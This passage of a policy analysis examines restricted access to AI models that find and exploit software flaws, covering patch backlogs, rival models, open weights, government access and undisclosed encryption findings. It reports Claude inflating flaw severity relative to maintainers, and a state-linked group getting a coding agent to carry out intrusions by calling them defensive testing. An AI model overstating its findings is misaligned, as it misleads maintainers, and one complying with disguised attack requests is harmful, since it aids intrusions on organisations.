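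Mosk's analysis stops in May, so it covers only two months after the launch. Mosk could not simply extend it, because the monthly number of flaws Oracle published rose from about 28 before April to 67 in April and May, and to more than 700 from June to September. If Oracle had Mythos Preview by June, it no longer belongs in the comparison group. If Oracle found these flaws with public models, restricted access mattered less than the main result suggests.

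The study also doesn't show whether users installed the patches, though the Verizon figures on slow patching suggest that many did not. It doesn't show whether early access made banks safer either. The catalogue mostly covers products that other people use, and JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named partners, had no entries during the period.

### The backlog of unpatched flaws

Partners found far more flaws than they published. On 22 May Anthropic said its roughly fifty partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms. Most of the flaws they found were therefore still private, which is normal in the first weeks because the industry usually allows about 90 days before publication.

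The count of 10,000 may also be too high. Anthropic separately used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious (high or critical severity), and Anthropic checked the rest. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. If the partners' finds held up at the same rate, about 6,200 would be serious. The number could be higher, because some partners may already have weeded out weaker reports.

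Epoch AI, a research group, instead counted serious published flaws from notable organisations. There were about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, which was about five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. But it is impossible to tell from these counts whether the increase came from a better model or a bigger effort. A jc-aiwiki summary of an earlier Epoch review points to the usage credits that partners had. The partners might also have found many more flaws with the same amount to spend on an older model.

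Patching is easiest to follow in open-source software because Anthropic publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
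| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about 3 fixes a day. The share they had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a fix roughly tripled. The dashboard doesn't count how many users installed the fixes.

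These are only the flaws that maintainers know about. By November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had checked 6,376 of them. From that group, the firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers, although some were duplicates or problems that a maintainer would be unlikely to fix. Anthropic blames the delay on the time people need to check each finding. The company now has a list of many flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about, and anyone who stole it would learn about them.

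Sending every vulnerability report at once wouldn't solve this, because maintainers need time to write patches. Anthropic reported in May that some had asked it to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Companies that fix their own code have done much better. With Mythos Preview's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. According to Anthropic, many partners were also using the model to write patches by June.

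In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's list of individual findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202, along with 247 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

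The mismatch may come from poor record-keeping, and Anthropic could have withdrawn a finding for reasons other than a false alarm. The gap in severity is more troubling. It is also hard to reconcile with the 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic reported in April from a small sample. When most reports look urgent but half are less urgent than claimed, maintainers will find it harder to fix the right ones first.

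Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's delay did no harm in those cases. But other people had evidently found or fixed the same flaws on their own, and attackers can also find flaws independently.

The backlog can grow even though Mosk found no slowdown, because he measured only disclosed flaws at well-funded companies and Linux distributors. Anthropic's totals mostly cover projects with fewer people and include flaws still in the backlog. The partners probably raised d while keeping r roughly steady, which corresponds to the 64% row in the first table. Many open-source projects look more like the second row, where faster discovery brings no gain.

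### How quickly a rival caught up

Restricted access helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began. On 30 April AISI published results showing that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

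On the AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts per model are too few to show reliably which is better. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 6 against 3 would turn up by chance more than a third of the time.

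Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level exercises and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI's first report gave Mythos Preview a score of 73%, but the 68.6% comes from a comparison on the hardest tasks in a set of 95, so the two scores probably don't cover the same exercises. Only scores from the same comparison can show which model was better, and those are close.

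Mythos Preview kept a clearer lead in building exploits. Mosk notes that on an academic test with 898 real flaws, it produced working exploits for 157, while GPT-5.5 did so for 120. That lead had some value, but it would not keep a determined attacker out for long.

Restricting access still had value after GPT-5.5 launched, because OpenAI kept the more permissive version for approved defenders. Epoch AI mentions the argument that Mythos Preview was overhyped, since GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. But the lack of a catastrophe alone doesn't show whether the danger was smaller than people feared, OpenAI's safeguards worked, or attackers needed more time.

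### Models that anyone can download

Releasing a model's weights ends restrictions on access more completely, because the developer can't even monitor who uses the model. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main figures from AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of the model.

On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants. The most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the test's 41 flaws.

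Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, as AISI usually does. For an attacker without special access, the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models was therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Finished AISI's simulated company network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About fifty organisations | 3 of 10 |
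| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Glasswing partners | 6 of 10 |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough hardware | 1 of 10 |

Less than four months after Anthropic announced the first model to finish this test, people could download another that sometimes finished it. Hardware still limits who can run it, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. A state or a rich criminal group could buy or rent them, but most small-time criminals would struggle to, as would most small hospitals that wanted to use the model for defence.

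In July AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. The estimate is based mostly on tests of single skills, plus a handful of simulated networks. If it still holds, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, would arrive between about March and June 2027. Such a model would be a much more serious release than Kimi K3, because Astra beat AISI's hardened network every time.

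### Whether restricting the model is enough

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that hacking ability belongs to the whole system: the model, the software around it and the instructions people give it. They conclude that restricting access to the model is necessary but not sufficient to control the danger.

Their main evidence is an experiment with a very small model and a program containing nine planted weaknesses. The model found all nine when it used a set of specially built tools, but without them it found none that a crash could confirm and pointed to the right line of code for only two. The team cites other work in which the same model's success rate on a set of tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the software around it.

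This is a good argument against judging a model by one test score, since an attacker with better tools may get much more out of the model, but it is a weaker argument against restricting access. Nearly all the ability in the experiment came from tools that experts had built by hand for that kind of search, whereas Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws with fairly simple tools and a one-paragraph prompt. A model that replaces expert tools is more useful to people without expertise, which is a reason to restrict it.

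Riegler and colleagues also want whoever builds the system around a model to be responsible for assessing what that system can do. They point out that the EU's AI Act has no clear category for such a builder. Their proposal would cover someone who turns a harmless-looking open-weight model into an attack system. Criminals are unlikely to submit an assessment, so the proposal would do more good with security companies and testing firms, which have reasons to follow the law.

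Commey argues that restricting access to a model leaves ordinary defenders behind for longer if skilled attackers find a substitute sooner than they do. A foreign intelligence service may steal the model, copy it or build its own, while a small hospital can only wait for a publicly available one.

He models this with rates, as in the race above. In his example, skilled attackers wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of those attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders, so immediate release would give more new ability to the defenders. But it would also help less skilled attackers, who would otherwise have had little chance of getting a substitute, and nobody could take the model back.

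Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for chosen defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. With his starting values, the head start performs slightly better than open weights with safeguards. He then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
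| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for chosen defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not the odds that a policy is right. Controlled access does best in 32.3% of cases when he widens the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrows them. It tends to do best when misuse by less skilled attackers would be severe and skilled attackers are slow to find a substitute. Commey also assumes that a substitute works either fully or not at all, so his model cannot represent Kimi K3, which could do some of what Mythos Preview did.

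A head start succeeds if the chosen defenders put protection in place before skilled attackers get a substitute for the model. If defenders do this at rate μ and attackers get a substitute at rate λ, the defenders come first with probability μ/(μ + λ), provided that the developer doesn't release the model in the meantime. This has the same form as the patching stage of the race. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the probability is 1 in 9, and keeping the model restricted for longer can't raise it.

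With his starting values, defenders take a little under five months. If attackers had to wait four to seven months for an open-weight model, defenders would finish first between 45% and 59% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because a state might get a substitute sooner, a poor criminal might not be able to run one, and nobody has measured how long defenders take.

Commey suggests tying a head start to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, as well as time. Mozilla would have met that standard for its browser within weeks. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November, more than three months after Kimi K3 became publicly available to download.

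## Banks, agencies and countries without access

When Anthropic chose about fifty organisations to receive Mythos Preview in April 2026, it left out nearly all the world's banks, hospitals, utilities and governments. Some of those left out got the model within weeks, others waited months, and companies from a few countries cannot apply. How much an organisation lost by being left out depended partly on whether it had staff to act on the model's findings, and partly on whether someone else was already fixing the software it used.

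### Smaller banks, utilities and hospitals

The largest American banks were the first banks to get access. Anthropic had named only JPMorganChase, but Gulf Times reported in April that Bank of America had been in Project Glasswing from the start. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup also had the model by then. Some banks without it questioned whether JPMorganChase had gained an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get the model, but that it was right to limit access for the time being.

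Michelle Bowman said that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos, and she promised that regulators would keep telling banks about the risks. But in her remarks, published on 1 May, she announced no plan to help banks get the model (Federal Reserve, 2026). At the end of May, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said UK banks had still not worked out access to it, Kutler and Weldon report. He thought a purely national approach could not work because banks in different countries are so closely connected.

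Power, water and health care companies mostly had to wait for access until 2 June, when Anthropic expanded the programme and acknowledged that they were underrepresented in its first group. Even then, it looked for organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. A small bank or hospital could use GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's safeguards on from late April, but could not have Mythos 5 scan its code until August, and then only on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

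Many of these organisations would have struggled to use the model anyway. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect could make economic sense when attackers seldom bothered with such small targets. AI changes that by making each attack cheaper.

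Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 1 in 10 chance of extorting $20,000, so it brings in $2,000 on average. A complete attempt with Mythos Preview would cost at least $5,000 by the BIS bulletin's estimate, so the attack would lose money on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168. At that price, the attack on the clinic would bring in about twelve times what it cost, but the criminal would still have to get around OpenAI's safeguards or wait for an equally capable open-weight model.

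Access to the model would do little for a clinic that cannot keep up with the flaws it already knows about. If a scan finds 200 real flaws and two technicians can together deal with five a week, the work takes 40 weeks. A third technician at the same pace would cut that to about 27 weeks. A better model might help them decide which flaws to deal with first, but it would also make the list longer.

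Large banks have a similar problem. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions have nothing set up to handle so many findings, and no one clearly responsible for how quickly they get fixed.

### How suppliers' fixes reach them

A small organisation writes little of its own software, so it can benefit from Mythos without using it, if its suppliers do. For example, Broadridge, whose systems many financial firms use, joined Glasswing in June to search its own code for flaws. If Broadridge fixes a flaw in a service it runs itself, its customers are safer the same day and may never hear of the flaw. For other kinds of software, the customer has to do some of the work.

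| Where the flaw is | Who can write the fix | What the small organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service it rents | The provider | Usually nothing |
| Ordinary software that updates itself | The maker | Leave updates on and restart |
| A core banking or hospital system | The maker | Test the update, schedule an outage and install it |
| Equipment the maker no longer supports | Often nobody | Replace it or cut it off from the network |
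| Its own code and settings | The organisation itself | Find the flaw and fix it |

Access to a restricted model helps most with the last row. The problem in the third and fourth rows is a shortage of people and money, and a hospital given a Mythos account would still have an old scanner that nobody can patch.

Suppliers' fixes also create work for customers. Mark McCreary of the law firm Fox Rothschild said Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Oracle were releasing many more patches because of Mythos, and he advised their customers to install patches faster. A customer that keeps its old pace leaves more published flaws unpatched for attackers to use. Mosk found no sign that attackers had exploited more of the partners' flaws so far, but his figures do not separate small victims from large ones.

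Some firms without access to Mythos bought a substitute. The security company Synack began selling a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment", in which its own AI agent looks for ways into a customer's systems. Banks may also have a legal reason to buy such a product. Thomas Vartanian, who heads the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, points out that they will have to work out whether the law expects them to use Mythos or something similar to show that they took enough care. In April, a small bank could have argued that nobody would sell it one, but that argument has become weaker as developers and security companies have begun selling such scans.

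### US agencies

The NSA was using Mythos by 19 April, Axios reported, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon applied the label after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A judge blocked the label in March. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI reportedly had the model as well.

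CISA, which helps defend banks, power plants and other infrastructure, did not have access to Mythos on 21 April. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, according to Axios. A briefing could prepare CISA for more flaws, but it would not help the agency look for them in government systems. The week before, CISA's acting director had told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Nobody has said publicly whether this was why CISA lacked access.

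By early July CISA was using Mythos to search the government's code for vulnerabilities, so it had gone without the model for between two weeks and three months after its launch. The agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security across the government, had already found many vulnerabilities, according to two sources in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Their severity is unknown.

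It is less clear whether the Treasury got access to Mythos, because no public report confirms it. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* reported the department's request in mid-April, and the two sides were still negotiating a week later. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explains that the model could help departments such as Treasury and Energy see where companies and local governments were vulnerable. The White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was setting up protections so that their agencies could use Mythos, according to iTnews' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*.

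The NSA, best known for spying, had the model before CISA, which advises water companies. This may not have been deliberate, since the NSA already had the classified systems and specialists needed to use the model. But the NSA also has reasons to keep some security flaws secret so that it can use them, whereas CISA's job is to get them fixed.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain got access early through AISI, which tested Mythos Preview in April. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over models and depends on their goodwill.

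In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1, which it had released only to US organisations.

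The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A month later, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which is consistent with that report.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer. In May the European Commission was pressing Anthropic for access while also talking to OpenAI, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the end of the month Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA had only an offer in June, although some reports that month counted it among the organisations with access.

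The two sides still had to agree on "secure access", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one question was how far the American company could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model. This worry is reasonable because Anthropic normally keeps traffic on Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, so an agency that scans its own code with the model may reveal its weaknesses to a foreign company.

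The US export order of 12 June then made Mythos 5 unavailable abroad. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the model stayed limited to approved US organisations for a time after the order ended. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get version 5.1.

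Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. Being able to ask a second developer helped the agency more that summer than its negotiations with Anthropic did.

| Body | April 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos by 19 April | Testing it in classified settings by late June |
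| CISA | No access on 21 April | Searching government code with it by early July |
| US Treasury | Negotiating | No public confirmation of access |
| UK AISI | Tested it | Did not get Mythos 5.1 in September |
| ENISA | No access | Offer in late May; testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |

The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they aim to have ready by the end of 2026. The platform could save ENISA from negotiating security terms again for every model, but it would not oblige American companies to supply their models.

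### What foreign users lost in June

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, American customers lost them too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. Customers who used the models through big cloud platforms lost them at the same time. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Continuity plans cover a supplier whose systems break down, but Anthropic's systems were working and the law had stopped it from providing the service.

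The direct damage was probably small. Both models had been available for only three days, so few customers can have relied on them heavily, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but the gap between American and foreign access to Mythos 5 lasted longer. Approved US organisations could use it again from 26 June, while ENISA was still waiting for access in August.

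Foreign governments reacted more to what the order showed was possible. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In India, Reddy argued in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the new American review adds to the uncertainty about who will get frontier models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the existing standards for access fragmented and said AI labs were setting them ad hoc.

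An article in Lawfare argues that such shutdowns push foreign customers towards Chinese and open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. This shows that customers can find alternatives, but it is weak evidence about the June order because the rise began long before it and cheap models attract users anyway. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually willing to switch.

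### Companies that developers exclude

Chinese companies already had no access before June, because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, wherever they operate. It does not offer its models in Russia either. A bank in Shanghai or Moscow therefore cannot apply for Mythos, however good its security team is.

This kind of exclusion is at least predictable, because companies can read the terms and plan around them. It is less effective against spies. In September 2025, the month the ban began, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. The operators had got the model to comply by describing the work as defensive testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward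 and Rogoyski note that nobody has independently verified the campaign's success, and that nationality rules are hard to enforce on individual accounts.

The ban therefore works better against companies that identify themselves honestly than against people who lie about who they are. It still has a security purpose, because the state could force a Chinese company with access to share it. But the ban also harms people outside China who own Chinese-made routers and other equipment, because the makers have to look for flaws without Mythos. Those makers can now use Kimi K3, a weaker model that anyone can download.

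### Access as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey concluded from these events in August that, for countries without a leading AI developer, access to frontier models is part of national defence. They argue that frontier models now matter in cyber attack and increasingly in defence, and that the countries that produce them, in practice the United States and China, can withdraw them within days. Attackers can meanwhile misuse ordinary commercial accounts or run open-weight models. In their view, a country could therefore lose the best tools for defence while still facing attackers with tools nearly as good.

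They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States once deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Other countries, including US allies, did not want to depend on a promise of access, so Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Copying that response for AI would be much harder. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A frontier model can also fall behind in months, while a satellite stays useful for many years. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single leading training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries should give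 up on training frontier models and concentrate on making sure they always have a usable one.

How much a country loses without access also depends on whose software it runs. Microsoft's patches reach banks in Lisbon and Chicago at the same time, so American access protects both. Lack of access leaves a gap in the code that only the country itself maintains, such as its tax system, its hospital record systems or the products of its own software makers. The danger is therefore smaller for a country that imports most of its software, a point Woodward and Rogoyski say little about. This also suggests that such a country should use any access it gets to check the code it maintains itself.

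### What the remedies would cost

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several remedies because each one fails in a different way. Any costs they give are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees from producer countries | Diplomatic concessions | The producer may break them in a crisis |
| Computing capacity at home to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Needs a good model to run |
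| Open-weight fallback, adapted to local needs | Under $10 million per model, plus computing capacity | Behind the frontier; future models may not be open |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled people may leave for better pay |
| Capacity shared between countries | Divided among members | Members must agree who uses it; the chips still come from abroad |
| Basic security | No estimate | Less effective against unknown flaws |

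A useful guarantee of access would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. It needs no hardware, but a country may have to make concessions to get it. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a closer partnership with the United States.

A country that wanted to run the open-weight model Kimi K3 domestically would need about $2 million to $3.2 million for the recommended 64 chips. This assumes the same price per chip as the large cluster above, $30,000 to $50,000, though a small buyer would probably pay more. One such installation might serve a government security team. Serving every hospital and utility at once would take many more, which is why the estimate for a whole country is so much higher.

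Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the model's parameters themselves, because a government could also close the website that distributes them. This became a practical concern in July, when reports said the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association of smaller technology companies objected in a letter on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington.

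For important systems, they also recommend two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and a tested open-weight model as a fallback. The United States adopted part of this advice for itself in a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which directs its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems. A European power company may find the advice harder to follow, because the second producer country is China and the company's regulators may object to a Chinese service.

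Basic security, the last item in the table, would be the first priority in most budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on patching, passwords and monitoring almost certainly protects a poor country more today than a pound spent on training a model. They also wrote that AI did not yet give attackers a way into systems with sound basic security. The Zero Energy results have since weakened that claim, because OpenAI's models broke into a network that followed many recommended practices. Basic security still stops cheaper attacks, but it is no longer a reason for a country to do without good models.

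### Objections to the argument

The danger may be overstated, because export controls on software don't work for long. The United States restricted the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread anyway and the controls had largely collapsed by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can fail slowly, and that a country locked out for a year suffers in the meantime. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in July, which suggests a shorter wait. But even a few months can matter, because OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt on AISI's hardest range to succeeding every time within one generation.

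Others expect the hacking ability of AI models to level off, which would let countries with older models catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski thought it unwise to plan on this, and the autumn's results have supported their view.

The June order may also have been a one-off. Officials withdrew it after 18 days, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them strong reason to lobby against another. But the White House again put American users first in September, then reversed itself within about three weeks. This looks more like case-by-case decisions than a settled policy of denying allies access, but unpredictable access still makes it hard for a hospital network to plan its defences.

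### Whether the US framework limits sharing with other governments

Allies cannot tell whether the next delay would be exceptional or routine, because the White House has not published its review framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) leaves open whether the framework bans sharing models with foreign governments. The published executive order contains no such ban, and its provision on trusted partners allows either including or excluding allies.

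The official who defended the September request told Politico that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the US was already reviewing new models before foreigners got access, whether or not the framework requires it. But ENISA had received GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, so the practice was not a general ban on sharing new models with foreign agencies. The October reversal reportedly concerned Britain's institute, and it is unclear whether other countries' testers got the same permission.

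One reason to let American agencies go first is that a government wants to repair its own systems before more people learn how to attack them. There is less reason to make a testing body like AISI wait. It needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models. Developers can fix such problems before launch only if AISI gets the model in time, and American users benefit from the fixes too.

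The administration could tell allies how long they will have to wait without revealing anything about its classified test. A fixed period, such as 14 days after the American review begins, would let ENISA or a foreign central bank plan its own testing. They could also tell whether a delay came from the developer or from Washington, which they had to learn from the press with Mythos 5.1.

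## When discoveries about encryption are kept from the public

On 2 December 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use. They did not say which encryption was affected or how bad the weaknesses were. A few developers and agencies knew more, and they urged everyone else, who could not see what was wrong, to start replacing old encryption.

Software makers can usually write a patch for an ordinary flaw before the details become public. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption can affect thousands of products from many makers at once, like a component shared by every bank in the twenty-bank example.

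### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto writes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi, and helps keep hackers out of cars and power grids.

The December warning is about public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. Public-key cryptography also lets a software maker sign an update so that a device can check who sent it. Someone who broke the key agreement could read a bank's traffic, and someone who could forge signatures could send the bank a malicious program that looked like a genuine update.

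Both jobs depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the main methods, uses the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant but would take far too long to recover them from the result. Elliptic-curve cryptography instead uses a calculation with points on a curve, and needs shorter keys.

A large enough quantum computer could undo both calculations. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but replaces those calculations with ones that should be hard to undo even with a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

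Nobody has a quantum computer that powerful yet, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data will leak if x + y is greater than z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is how many years it will be until attackers can break the old encryption. A bank that must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 4 years to switch is safe only if the old encryption lasts at least 14 years. The bank can estimate x and y itself, but the secret findings are relevant to estimating z.

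### The lattice results of 30 November

Two days before the warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and these standards rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

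The attack needs a quantum computer and beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than today's. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* explains that it is considerably slower at current sizes. As a made-up example, suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^20. At n = 100, the new attack is slower, taking 10^40 steps compared with about 10^30 for the old one. At n = 1,000, it is far faster, taking 10^60 steps compared with about 10^301.

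Before publishing the results, Anthropic showed them to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the panel judged the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve, however. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", but it still recommends both standards.

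These papers concern the new encryption, while the secret findings concern the old. People easily confuse the two because both involve Anthropic and became news in the same week. An operator who mixed them up might delay the switch that the government was asking for.

### The unpublished findings

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the other weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said only that the discoveries came in "recent months".

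The public first heard about the discoveries on 2 December. The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

In a separate release that day, the NSA told operators of national security systems (the government's classified and military networks) to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but a bank's head of security who read both would not know whether to act this week or this year.

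A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He then walked this back and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, calls "not very clear".

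On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, points out that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to address only the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures.

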